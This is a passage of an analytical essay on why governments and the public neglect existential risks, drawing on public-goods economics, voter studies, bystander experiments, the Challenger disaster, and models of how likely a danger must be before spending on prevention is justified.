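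These answers don't show what people would give up. Slower AI development is a vague sacrifice, and for someone who expects AI to do more harm than good, as 53% did in the Quinnipiac survey, it may not be a sacrifice at all. A question about a tax rise, or about closing a hospital to pay for a pandemic laboratory, would be more informative. Research on spending has a similar weakness. *Credible Threat*, a 2020 study, found that people who felt more threatened by the coronavirus or by climate change were also more in favour of government spending on research to reduce that risk, even after the researchers allowed for politics and several other factors. But people reported both their fear and their support in the same questionnaire, and none of them had to pay for the research.

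Votes are even harder to predict, because a voter who chooses a candidate for one view has to accept the candidate's other views too. If 73% of people are concerned about AI and survival but nearly all of them vote on prices or healthcare, a politician can ignore their concern without losing many votes. But polls that show an issue is a low priority can also understate how much it will affect later elections. Jain compares AI with abortion in the United States. Polls had shown that overturning *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, would be unpopular, but they gave little idea of how badly it would hurt the Republicans in 2022, after it had happened. Public opinion on AI might change just as abruptly after a disaster, but with an existential risk, that could be too late.

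A government may be acting on a risk even when the public shows little concern, as the little-known searches for asteroids show. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts who was most vulnerable to AI risks and who was most responsible for dealing with them. The experts judged ordinary users and the general public most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to AI developers and governments, which have their own reasons for acting or failing to act.

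## Why governments and groups leave extreme risks unattended

A government can neglect an extreme risk even if its ministers and voters all judge the danger correctly. Safety from extinction is a global public good, so each country has a reason to wait for the others to pay for it.

### Who pays for a safeguard that protects everyone

Suppose that a country has 4% of the world's population, or 320 million people, which is slightly fewer than the United States. It is considering a safeguard that would lower an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year by one hundredth. That risk amounts to 800,000 expected deaths a year, so the safeguard would avert 8,000 of them, including 320 in the country itself. If the government values averting a death at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the benefit to its own citizens is

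320 × $10 million = $3.2 billion a year

At the same value per life, the benefit to everyone now alive is $80 billion. The table shows what happens if the country pays the whole cost.

| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Net gain to the country | Net gain to the world |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | $1.2 billion | $78 billion |
| $10 billion | −$6.8 billion | $70 billion |

The $10 billion safeguard would bring the world benefits worth eight times its cost. A government that cares only about its living citizens will still reject it, even if everyone judges the risk correctly.

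The obvious solution is for countries to share the cost. If 25 countries of this size each paid $400 million, each would come out $2.8 billion ahead. But a country that refused to pay would gain even more if the others covered its share, and there is no world government to tax it.

Even the $2 billion safeguard might go unbought. Any of the 25 countries would gain by paying for it alone, but each would rather another country did. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose that the countries decide at the same moment, without talking, and each stays out with probability q. Paying leaves a country with $1.2 billion for certain. Staying out gives it $3.2 billion if at least one of the other 24 pays, and nothing otherwise. The two choices are equally attractive when

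3.2 × (1 − q²⁴) = 1.2

which makes q about 0.98. The chance that nobody pays is then q²⁵, or about 61%. With only two countries it would be 39%, so having more potential volunteers makes things worse. Real governments do talk to each other, which should help.

The country's share of the benefit is much smaller than 4% if future generations count. On Bostrom's estimate of at least 10¹⁶ lives to come, its 320 million citizens are at most about one in 31 million of the people with something to lose. Future people can't vote, and although a government can leave debts to its own citizens' grandchildren, it can't charge other countries' grandchildren or people who will live in 10,000 years. Jason Matheny made a similar argument in a 2007 paper quoted in Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). He called extinction risks market failures because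 an individual who invests in reducing them "enjoys no perceptible benefit".

The public good problem only partly explains why governments neglect extreme risks. In the example, a purely selfish country would still pay up to $3.2 billion a year to reduce the risk by a hundredth. The figures are invented, but they suggest that large countries have selfish reasons to spend a lot. If they spend almost nothing, there must be another cause as well.

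### What spending comparisons prove

Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* that the international body responsible for the ban on biological weapons has a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant. That body, the Implementation Support Unit of the Biological Weapons Convention, had about $1.4 million in 2019, while a McDonald's cost about $2.8 million a year to run. Ord also writes that humanity spends less on preventing existential risks than on ice cream, a market worth some $60 billion in 2018.

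The first comparison shows that money is not the obstacle. More than 180 countries belong to the convention, so $1.4 million comes to less than $8,000 each, and governments are unlikely to be holding back to save so little. The budget more likely reflects how little they want the unit to do. The unit organises meetings and collects members' reports, but it has no power to inspect laboratories, and doubling its budget would not change that. The comparison also does not show how much the world spends on preventing biological attacks, because governments pay for vaccines, disease monitoring and biodefence out of their own budgets.

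The ice cream comparison depends on what counts as preventing existential risk. A total that includes stockpiles of antiviral drugs will be much larger than one that includes only projects meant to prevent extinction. Even an agreed total wouldn't establish neglect, because spending on ice cream doesn't show what more money for prevention would achieve. A better test would measure the return on prevention, which two researchers have tried to do for natural disasters.

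### Voters who reward relief but not prevention

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers who lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood defences and earthquake planning. Between 1985 and 2004, natural disasters caused an average of $16.5 billion in damage a year. The federal government spent $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

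Healy and Malhotra found that voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief, but they could not detect any reward for preparedness. Where relief rose from $1 to $10 a person over the three years before an election, the party's vote share rose by about 0.77 percentage points. They estimated that an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Because they followed the same counties from one election to the next, lasting differences between counties can't explain the result.

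To find out what preparedness was worth, they checked whether counties that had received more of it later suffered less damage. An increase of 1% in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by an estimated 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so 0.105% of it was about $49.4 million. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, and 1% of that is $6.7 million. Each dollar therefore prevented about

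$49.4 million / $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

of damage in a single cycle. Flood defences last longer than four years, so Healy and Malhotra also added up the later benefits, assuming 4% interest and a 6% loss of effectiveness each year. That brought the total to about $15.

The estimate is rough. Statistical uncertainty about the 0.105% alone means that each dollar spent could have returned anywhere from about $1.60 to $13 in one cycle, though even the low end is more than was spent. The estimate is also an average, so if officials had already paid for the most urgent projects, the next dollar would have achieved less.

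Healy and Malhotra found little support for short-sightedness as an explanation of the voters' behaviour, since voters ignored preparedness even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. Voters rewarded only relief paid directly to individuals. Relief for whole communities, such as clearing debris, won no more votes than preparedness did. Voters may therefore prefer benefits they receive personally, which would be the public good problem on a smaller scale. They may also not have noticed the preparedness spending, which never averaged more than $1.59 a person in the three years before an election, whereas relief reached $68 before the 2004 election. But Healy and Malhotra found no sign that voters rewarded even the largest preparedness projects.

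Politicians seem to have responded to these incentives. Before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief. By 2004 it spent one cent, or five cents counting grants to fire departments, which were mostly a response to terrorism. Emergency officials told Healy and Malhotra that critics focused on failures to help victims after the Loma Prieta earthquake and Hurricane Andrew.

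The study doesn't cover existential risks, but governments' incentives to prevent them look weaker still. Preventing extinction involves no payments to individuals, and if a government failed to prevent it, no voters would survive to vote that government out.

### Disasters that never happen

When prevention works, nothing happens, and the people who paid for it may conclude they wasted their money. This is the preparedness paradox. In the late 1990s, for example, companies and governments repaired software that stored years as two digits and might have failed in January 2000. Very little went wrong, and people later called the repairs an overreaction.

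They had a point, because nothing would have happened if the danger had been imaginary either. Suppose that someone thinks a danger is as likely as not to be real, and that preparation would prevent the disaster nine times out of ten if it is. When nothing happens, the probability she gives to the danger having been real should fall from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 47%

A quiet January should therefore hardly change her mind. The mistake is to treat it as proof that there was never any danger.

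Officials can learn more about whether a precaution was needed by looking at places that didn't take it. Critics of the Y2K software repairs pointed out that countries such as Italy had done much less and also had few problems. When a threat affects the whole world, there is no unprepared place to compare with.

In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Wiener (2016) argues that rare catastrophes differ from other risks because societies cannot learn from experience with them. His title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource, such as the fish in a sea, each have a reason to take too much. Societies can overcome that problem because they see the losses mount and learn to agree on limits. A catastrophe that may happen only once gives them no such chance to learn. Since many uncertain risks leave time to correct a mistake, Wiener concludes that the best case for early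 precaution rests on the lack of any chance to learn rather than on uncertainty.

Wiener attributes the neglect of these risks partly to psychology, including people's difficulty recalling examples and the numbing effect of mass death. He also blames underdeterrence, meaning that the threat of punishment does too little to discourage people from taking the risk. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs an experiment with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 million, because a court could take no more than the company owns, and could take nothing if the experiment killed everyone.

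Public pressure might make up for weak penalties, but Wiener expects the public to worry less than experts about rare catastrophes, although it usually worries more than experts about dangers that people have experienced. The recent polls on AI don't fit his expectation well, since most Americans say they are concerned about its threat to human survival. But few voters make AI a top issue, so their concern may not put much pressure on politicians.

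### Waiting for someone else to react

People can fail to act together even when they can see the danger. In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were waiting. According to the blog post *Bystander Apathy*, 75% of those who were alone reported it. When three participants waited together, somebody reported the smoke in only 38% of the groups. When one participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, the participant reported it 10% of the time.

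If each member of a group of three had behaved as people did alone, the chance of at least one report would have been

1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%

FORRT's *Bystander Effect*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives Latané and Darley's two explanations for the effect. One is diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less because they assume somebody else will act. The other is social inhibition, in which people hesitate because others seem calm. One of their experiments points to diffusion of responsibility. Over an intercom, participants heard a stranger apparently having a seizure, and they could not see how anyone else was reacting. Everyone who believed they were the only listener helped, compared with 62% of those who believed four others were listening.

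Social inhibition probably mattered more in the smoke-filled room, where the participants themselves were in danger and could see each other's faces. It can be reasonable to be reassured by other people's calm if they have thought about the smoke and decided that it is harmless, but not if they are hiding their worry while they wait to see what you do. Governments could mislead each other in the same way. A minister who sees that no other country is preparing for an engineered pandemic may assume that the others have studied the danger and dismissed it, when they have actually been waiting to see what she does.

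Later research supports Latané and Darley's basic finding but gives a more favourable picture of groups. Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, reviewed decades of experiments and found that a person is generally less likely to help when others are present, though the effect is weaker in dangerous emergencies. But a victim needs only one person to help. Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be helped?*, studied security camera footage of public conflicts in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander helped in nine out of ten conflicts, and typically three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). Help was also more likely when more people were present.

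These results are compatible. If a lone bystander has a 75% chance of helping, and each person in a crowd of ten has only a 25% chance, the crowd is still more likely to produce a helper, because 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%. In the smoke experiment, however, three people together did worse than one person alone, probably because a street fight is easy to recognise, while smoke may be only steam or a faulty heater. An existential risk that experts argue about is more like the smoke. If the analogy holds, clearer evidence of the danger would help more than making more people aware of it.

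### Leaving complicated problems to the government

Some people may avoid finding out whether a danger exists. In *On the Perpetuation of Ignorance* (2012), Shepherd and Kay argue that people who feel unable to understand a problem come to depend on the government to handle it. This dependence makes them want to trust the government, and they protect that trust by avoiding information that might undermine it.

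In one study, 48 Canadian students read about two experimental sources of energy, half in a simple description and half in a technical one. Those who read the technical version understood less but trusted the government more to manage the technology (6.31 versus 5.39 on a scale from 1 to 9). One might have expected less trust, since a complicated technology is harder to manage.

In another study, 58 Canadians read a simple or a complex account of the economy during a recession. They then ticked things they could do to get through the recession from a list of 18. Those who had read the complex account ticked an average of 5.1, while the others ticked 7.2. They also felt more dependent on the government, trusted it more and were keener to avoid economic news. In a third study, of 163 Americans, people who found the management of natural resources complicated were more inclined to avoid bad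 news about a future oil shortage. This link was clear among those who had read that 40 years of oil remained, but much weaker among those who had read that 240 years remained.

The evidence is fairly weak, because several samples were small and some of the main results only just reached statistical significance. The effect of complexity also varied from person to person. In a study of 197 Americans, a complex account of the economy made those badly affected by the recession less willing to read negative articles about it, but made those less affected more willing.

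The blog post *Large scale problems, cognitive biases, and existential risk* suggests that Shepherd and Kay's findings may explain why people are so reluctant to look at existential risk, since no problem is larger. One reader replied that it is sensible to leave such problems to specialists, because if each of us spent our evenings studying every threat to humanity, it would make practically no difference to any of them. This is a good objection, and it restates the public good argument. The oil study raises another doubt, because someone who thinks extinction is centuries away may feel no need to avoid the subject.

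Leaving a problem to the government makes sense only if the government is dealing with it. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that politicians attend to what voters reward. If voters assume that officials are dealing with a risk, and officials are waiting for voters to care about it, neither may act for a long time.

### Ridicule and the Challenger launch

People who recognise a danger may keep quiet about it for fear of looking foolish. Critch and Krueger suggest this happened with AI. The idea that AI might destroy humanity first became popular as science fiction, and they think sensational media coverage deterred some academics from writing about it. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) criticises a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. Price, a philosopher, does not say how large the risk is, but he argues that the editors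 could not have had the expertise to rule it out. Neither work measures how many people have kept quiet for fear of ridicule, which would be difficult because their silence leaves no record. The fear can't have been overwhelming by then, since leading AI scientists had signed the statement on extinction a month before the editorial appeared.

Speaking up is not always enough. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded after launch, killing all seven people on board. O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, had failed after a night of freezing weather. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had foreseen the problem six months earlier. According to Price, Roger Boisjoly and four other engineers spent hours the day before arguing that the launch would be too dangerous. Thiokol's managers agreed at first and recommended a delay. NASA officials objected,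 and one asked, "When do you want me to launch—next April?" The managers then overruled their engineers.

The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped to investigate the accident, found that engineers at NASA put the risk of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 launches. NASA's management told the investigators that it aimed for 1 in 100,000. Shuttles had flown 24 times before without a loss, which may have been reassuring. But if the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights was

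0.99²⁴ ≈ 79%

so the record gave almost no reason to prefer the managers' figure. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

The psychological explanations for neglect don't fit this case very well. The engineers had recognised the danger and described it to the people in charge, who could easily imagine a rocket exploding. But the engineers lacked the authority to stop the launch, and the people with that authority had a schedule to keep. A government might similarly fail to act on an existential risk that its scientists have recognised.

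One accident supports only limited conclusions, particularly one that became famous because the engineers were right. No commission investigates the launches that go ahead safely despite someone's objections, and a space agency that gave in to every objection would never launch anything.

### Protection from false alarms

The same reasoning can justify governments' caution. Officials hear many warnings of disasters, most of which never come. If they insist on evidence from past events, they avoid spending money on imaginary dangers, and planning only a few years ahead keeps them from committing decades of spending to a forecast that may be wrong. Acting on a false alarm can also do harm. In 1976 the American government vaccinated some 45 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never arrived, and the vaccine probably caused several hundred cases of a paralysing nerve disorder.

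Whether this caution is wise depends on the stakes. Suppose officials receive 100 warnings, only one of which is genuine, and they can't tell which. Responding to each costs $1 billion, so responding to all costs $100 billion. If the real disaster would do $20 billion of damage, they should ignore every warning and pay for the repairs. If it would do $1 trillion of damage, they should respond to all 100, although 99 responses will be wasted. Price makes the same point with examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms treat many people for heart attacks who turn out not to be having one, because missing a real one is worse, and courts let some guilty people go because convicting the innocent is worse.

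Officials who demand a precedent would reject every warning of human extinction, true or false, because humans have never gone extinct. They can use other evidence. The physicists who worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere calculated whether it could, at a tiny fraction of the cost of the bomb project. Investigating a warning usually costs much less than acting on it, so a government can afford to investigate many more dangers than it could guard against.

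False alarms are a problem even when the stakes are extreme, because a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely. A government that took drastic action on every speculative risk could be more dangerous than one that ignored them all. Wiener warns about trade-offs between risks, and Bostrom feared that speculative risks might become an excuse for aggression or oppression.

Healy and Malhotra found that the US federal government spent nearly $16 on disaster relief for every dollar it spent on preparedness. The wish to avoid false alarms cannot explain this, because floods and hurricanes strike the United States repeatedly and nobody needed to speculate about them.

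## The argument that recognition must come first

American spending on floods and hurricanes shows that recognising a danger doesn't guarantee action. Campaigners against existential risks nevertheless tend to start with recognition, because they assume that nobody will reduce a danger without first believing in it. Stage theories in psychology make a similar assumption about individuals. People mean several different things by this assumption, and most of them are not obvious.

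### Four claims about recognition

Written out in steps, the argument is short:

1. An existential risk will fall only if somebody deliberately reduces it.
2. Nobody can deliberately reduce a risk without recognising it.
3. Therefore an existential risk will fall only if somebody recognises it.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. But people who say that recognition must come first may have any of these claims in mind:

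- An agent cannot deliberately reduce a risk that it does not recognise.
- No risk falls unless someone recognises it.
- A society acts on a risk only once the public recognises it.
- Once people recognise a risk, they will act on it.

The claim that people must recognise a risk before they can deliberately reduce it is close to true by definition. Reducing a risk deliberately means doing something because you think it will lower the risk. To think that, you must have judged the risk real enough to affect what you do, which is what recognition means here. There are marginal exceptions, such as a technician who checks the air filters in a virus laboratory only because her contract requires it and never thinks about pandemics, though whoever wrote the contract presumably did. Because the claim is nearly a definition, it doesn't show whether more recognition would make anyone safer.

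The other three claims are empirical. Bostrom's example of ordinary pandemic precautions casts doubt on the claim that a risk falls only if someone recognises it. A defender could reply that the risk would fall further if health ministries had an extinction-level pandemic in mind. That is plausible, but it would show only that recognition helps, and the argument above was meant to show that recognition is necessary.

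Whether the public has to recognise a risk probably depends on what has to be done. A handful of physicists could check in secret whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but a government would find it much harder to shut down a profitable industry without voters who understood why. Recognition is not always enough, since engineers recognised the danger before the *Challenger* launch and the shuttle flew anyway. The weaker claim that recognition makes action more likely could still be true, and researchers can test it.

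The usual mistake is to support one of the empirical claims with the one that is true by definition. A campaigner may say that we need to raise public awareness because nobody can fight a danger they can't see. That reason shows that somebody must see the danger, but not that the public must see it or will do anything about it.

### Recognising a danger that has never happened

People come to recognise most dangers after the first disaster. Price mentions the *Titanic*, which sailed on at speed despite warnings of ice. Within two years of its sinking in 1912, governments had set up a patrol to track icebergs in the North Atlantic. Nobody would be left to learn from an extinction, so people have to recognise an existential risk before the disaster happens.

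Trial and error also makes some things safer without anyone understanding the danger. Builders can settle on a sound design because the unsound ones fell down and nobody copied them. This can't work for extinction either, because nobody would survive to try again. That supports the premise that only deliberate effort reduces existential risks, but doesn't prove it, because precautions against smaller dangers may also reduce them. People can also learn from smaller disasters of the same kind. Governments can learn something from a pandemic that kills millions about one that could kill everyone. The case for early recognition is therefore strongest for dangers that have no smaller versions, such as the ignition of the atmosphere.

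Without a first failure to learn from, decision makers depend heavily on experts. As rules of thumb for novel risks, Price suggests that they listen to people whose training or experience makes them better sources of advice, expect unwelcome news from them, and remember that others may attack these experts because their advice is expensive. A hospital manager, for example, should not be able to overrule consultants on critical care just because he finds them annoying.

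These rules work best when everyone can tell who the experts are. The engineers who warned about *Challenger* had designed the part that failed. Price accepts that this is less clear with AI, where leading scientists disagree about the danger. He also points out that NASA had committees to weigh the engineers' advice, and that similar institutions for AI did not yet exist when he was writing.

### How likely a danger has to be

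A person can recognise a risk while thinking that the disaster will probably never happen. A simple calculation gives an idea of how probable it has to be before action makes sense. Suppose that a disaster has probability p and would cause a loss L, and that some measure costing C would remove a share r of the risk. The measure lowers the probability of disaster by p × r, so it averts an expected loss of p × r × L. It is worth its cost when

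p × r × L > C

or, rearranged, when

p > C / (r × L)

To put numbers on this, value each of 8 billion lives at $5 million. That is half the American figure used earlier, because most people are much poorer than Americans. The loss L is then $4 × 10¹⁶. If a measure costs $1 billion and removes 1% of the risk, the threshold is

10⁹ / (0.01 × 4 × 10¹⁶) = 0.0000025

or 2.5 in a million. Someone who is 99.99% sure that the danger is imaginary still gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is 40 times the threshold. By this standard, very little recognition is needed.

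The answer depends heavily on the cost and effectiveness of the measure:

| Cost of the measure | Share of the risk removed | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 1 in 400,000 |
| $1 billion | 0.01% | 1 in 4,000 |
| $100 billion | 1% | 1 in 4,000 |
| $100 billion | 0.01% | 1 in 40 |

The share of an existential risk that a measure would remove matters just as much as the probability of the risk and is often harder to estimate, but people argue mostly about the probability. Two people could agree that an engineered pandemic has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone and still disagree about spending $1 billion to prevent it, because one thinks the money would remove 1% of the risk and the other thinks 0.01%.

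The threshold also depends on whose lives are counted. A country with 4% of the world's population that counts only its own citizens' lives would need a probability 25 times as high, or 1 in 16,000, to justify funding the $1 billion measure by itself.

A measure that passes the threshold is worth more than it costs, but the same money might do more good elsewhere. The most effective health charities can save a life for roughly $5,000, so $1 billion might save 200,000 people if the charities could spend it all at that rate. The measure that removes 1% of the risk would save more people in expectation only if p × 0.01 × 8 billion exceeded 200,000, which raises the threshold a thousandfold, to 1 in 400. An official who compares the measure with ordinary safety regulation and one who compares it with malaria nets could therefore reach opposite conclusions even if they agree about the danger.

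None of these figures includes any value for future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should leave future generations out of the main case for prevention. An argument based on the vast number of people still to be born implies that we should reduce existential risk even if that requires extreme sacrifices from us, which a democratic government can't adopt as policy. They think standard cost-benefit analysis already supports doing much more to prevent catastrophes.

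The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than average annual income even in the United States. If the danger falls within the next 20 years, that could justify spending about 5% of national income every year, depending on how effectively the spending reduces the risk. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1% a year is justified for the sake of people alive today.

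### Big bang, low bar

Price states the same idea as a safety rule, that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks people forget this because it has no memorable name. Scientists and journalists all know the phrase "correlation is not causation", which makes it easier to catch people confusing the two, so he proposes the slogan "big bang, low bar".

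He is arguing against the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* (2023). Price and Connelly (2023) first replied to it the following month, in *Nature and the Machines*. The editors complained that talk of doomsday encourages countries to race each other to develop AI, which attracts investment to technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. They also complained that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

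Price replies that the burden of proof is heavier for those who dismiss a danger of extinction, because missing a real one is so much worse than raising a false alarm. A scientist who wants to dismiss such a danger must therefore be extremely confident, and must have allowed for the chance that she is wrong. He thinks the editors had not tried to meet that standard.

But their complaints were mostly about the effects of talking about extinction, which Price's rule doesn't address. If warnings about AI speed up an arms race, then publicity increases the risk. In the formula above, r would be negative, and a larger loss would make the warnings worse. Anyone defending public warnings has to show that they help, or at least do no harm.

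There is little evidence that warnings about extinction do harm. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) broke the complaint into steps and looked for support for each. Investment in generative AI had nearly octupled in a year, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction was the reason. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have produced both the investment and the alarm. They also note that academics, politicians and members of civil society signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as well as executives. Their analysis shows that the complaint is unproven, but it doesn't show that warnings are harmless.

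Price recommends that the same community of researchers and regulators work on both present and future dangers, partly because decisions about technology made now may limit what people can do later.

### Very small probabilities

Price suggests commercial aviation as a starting point for deciding how much risk we should accept from an AI that could kill everyone. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around 1 in 10 million per flight. He calls this a very crude upper limit.

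Taken literally, his principle would demand far more. If an airliner carries 200 people, a 1 in 10 million chance of a crash means 0.00002 expected deaths. To match that figure, a technology that could kill 8 billion people could carry a risk of at most 1 in 400 trillion. Nobody could show that any new technology meets such a standard.

This is a version of the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet and promises you an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but however small a probability you give to his promise, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Someone could use the same trick to block any technology by inventing a large enough catastrophe.

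Price replies that, in practice, decision makers should rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, which a mugger doesn't have. Price adds that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, so the objection doesn't apply. The formula suggests a third reply. If L counts only people now alive, it can't grow without limit, so the threshold for the $1 billion measure stays at 1 in 400,000 whatever the mugger says. The problem becomes serious when future generations count, because with Bostrom's estimate of at least 10¹⁶ lives to come, the threshold falls to 1 in 500 billion.

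Some thinkers would ignore probabilities below a certain level. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), on his blog Reflective Altruism, the philosopher David Thorstad lists several proposed limits: 1 in 100,000 from the Marquis de Condorcet, 1 in a million from the mathematician Émile Borel, and about 1 in 2,000 trillion from the contemporary philosopher Bradley Monton. It matters which probability one compares with these limits. At the threshold, the danger itself has a probability of 2.5 in a million, which is above Borel's limit, but the chance that the $1 billion measure prevents extinction is only a hundredth of that, or 1 in 40 million, which is below it.

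The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, reply that people sensibly protect themselves against small risks. Driving 500 miles carries about a 1 in a million chance of death, and nobody thinks wearing a seat belt is fanatical. They also suggest that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI, which is about the threshold Condorcet set. The comparison with driving is imperfect because a driver takes the same small risk many times, so that it adds up to a substantial one, while a government may pay for a particular safeguard only once.

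### Choosing the most alarming estimate

Price's reply that the estimates for AI are far from tiny depends on those estimates being roughly right. There is reason to suspect that the highest ones are too high, even if nobody is biased. Suppose threat A has a true probability of 0.25% and threat B has one of 1%. If researchers estimate A at 2% and B at 1.1%, they will conclude that A is the greater danger only because they overestimated it. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse.

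In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) tried to work out how large the effect could be by simulating a researcher who estimates the probabilities of 100 threats and picks the highest. Each estimate had about a two in three chance of falling within a factor of 100 of the truth, a spread he based on how widely experts disagree. In the median run, the researcher overestimated the top threat by a factor of 60,000.

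If real estimates were that far off, it would change what we should do. Dividing a 1% estimate by 60,000 gives 1 in 6 million, which is well below the threshold of 1 in 400,000. But the factor depends heavily on the assumptions. It was about 1,000 when the researcher considered only ten threats, and a little over 100 in a run with smaller errors and more variation among the true probabilities. Dividing 1% by 100 gives 1 in 10,000, which is still well above the threshold.

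The model's conclusion also follows almost directly from one of its assumptions. titotal drew the true probabilities from a distribution in which only 1 threat in 100,000 has a real probability of 1% or more. With 100 threats, there is about a 1 in 1,000 chance that any of them is that dangerous, so the distribution alone makes an estimate of 1% nearly certain to be wrong. titotal says this distribution is the weakest part of the model and that no one can check it, because extinction has never happened.

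One reader objected that several people had identified AI as a danger independently, often before anyone ranked it against other threats. titotal thinks these researchers influenced each other too much for their agreement to mean much. Another reader noted that if all the estimates are equally uncertain, the threat with the highest estimate is still the best guess for the most dangerous one, however inflated that estimate is. That changes when some estimates are much more uncertain than others. In a simulation with both kinds, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-studied one but was actually a quarter as dangerous.

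The curse is a good reason to lower a frightening estimate that rests on little evidence, though I would not trust anyone's figure for how much. It does little to justify ignoring the threat. titotal agrees that bioterrorism and nuclear attacks are worth preventing even if they would leave most people alive.

### When greater danger does not strengthen the case

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that a higher probability of extinction does not always make preventing it more valuable for someone whose main concern is humanity's long future. He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord, in which each century that humanity survives has the same value v and each century carries the same probability p of extinction.

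Let V be the expected value of the future at the start of a century. Humanity survives the century with probability 1 − p. If it does, it gains v and then faces exactly the same prospects again, so

V = (1 − p)(v + V)

Solving this gives V = v(1 − p)/p, and surviving the century is therefore worth v + V = v/p. Now suppose that some action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later centuries alone. (This f is the share called r above.) The action raises the chance of surviving the century by f × p, so it is worth

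f × p × v/p = f × v

The probability of extinction cancels out. Halving a 20% risk adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is half a century's value. Halving a 2% risk adds only one percentage point, but survival is then worth 50 centuries, so the gain is the same. A higher risk makes this century's danger more urgent, but it also means that humanity will probably die out soon afterwards even if it survives this century.

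Pessimism weakens the case for an action that removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk rather than a fraction of it. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. Thorstad finds the same pattern if each century is more valuable than the last. If value grows by the same amount each century, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5v at a risk of 20% and 50v at a risk of 0.2%.

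This is awkward for campaigners who try to win support by persuading people that the danger is very high. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* concludes that they would do well to stop arguing this way, because it helps their opponents.

### If the danger is temporary

The usual reply is that the risk won't stay constant. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" after they invent technologies powerful enough to destroy them, and become much safer if they learn to control those technologies. If he was right, getting through a dangerous century would be worth a great deal, because a long and safe future could follow.

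Suppose that the danger lasts N centuries, after which the risk falls to a much lower level q. Reducing this century's risk secures the safe future only if it prevents an extinction that would otherwise have happened, which has probability f × p, and humanity then survives the other N − 1 dangerous centuries. The safe future is worth about v/q, so the main part of the gain is roughly

f × p × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ × v/q

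Thorstad's figures for removing a tenth of a 20% risk show how much depends on N and q:

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% | Later risk of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

With constant risk, the same action would be worth 0.1v. A short dangerous period can therefore make the action hundreds of times more valuable, while a long one makes almost no difference. Thorstad compares this to having a 20% chance of dying each day. You should do all you can to survive if the danger lasts a weekend, but if it lasts a year, you will almost certainly die whatever you do and might as well enjoy the time you have.

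If the danger is temporary, a higher risk also makes action more urgent up to a point, as it ordinarily does. The expression p × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ rises with p until p reaches 1/N, then falls. A higher risk therefore strengthens the case for action until it reaches 50% a century if the danger lasts two centuries, or 10% if it lasts ten.

Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. Pessimists think that risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will presumably be more destructive. Safety research doesn't always help either, since a system that could deflect an asteroid away from the Earth could also deflect one towards it. He leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI would end the dangerous period, which he says would take more than a paper to assess.

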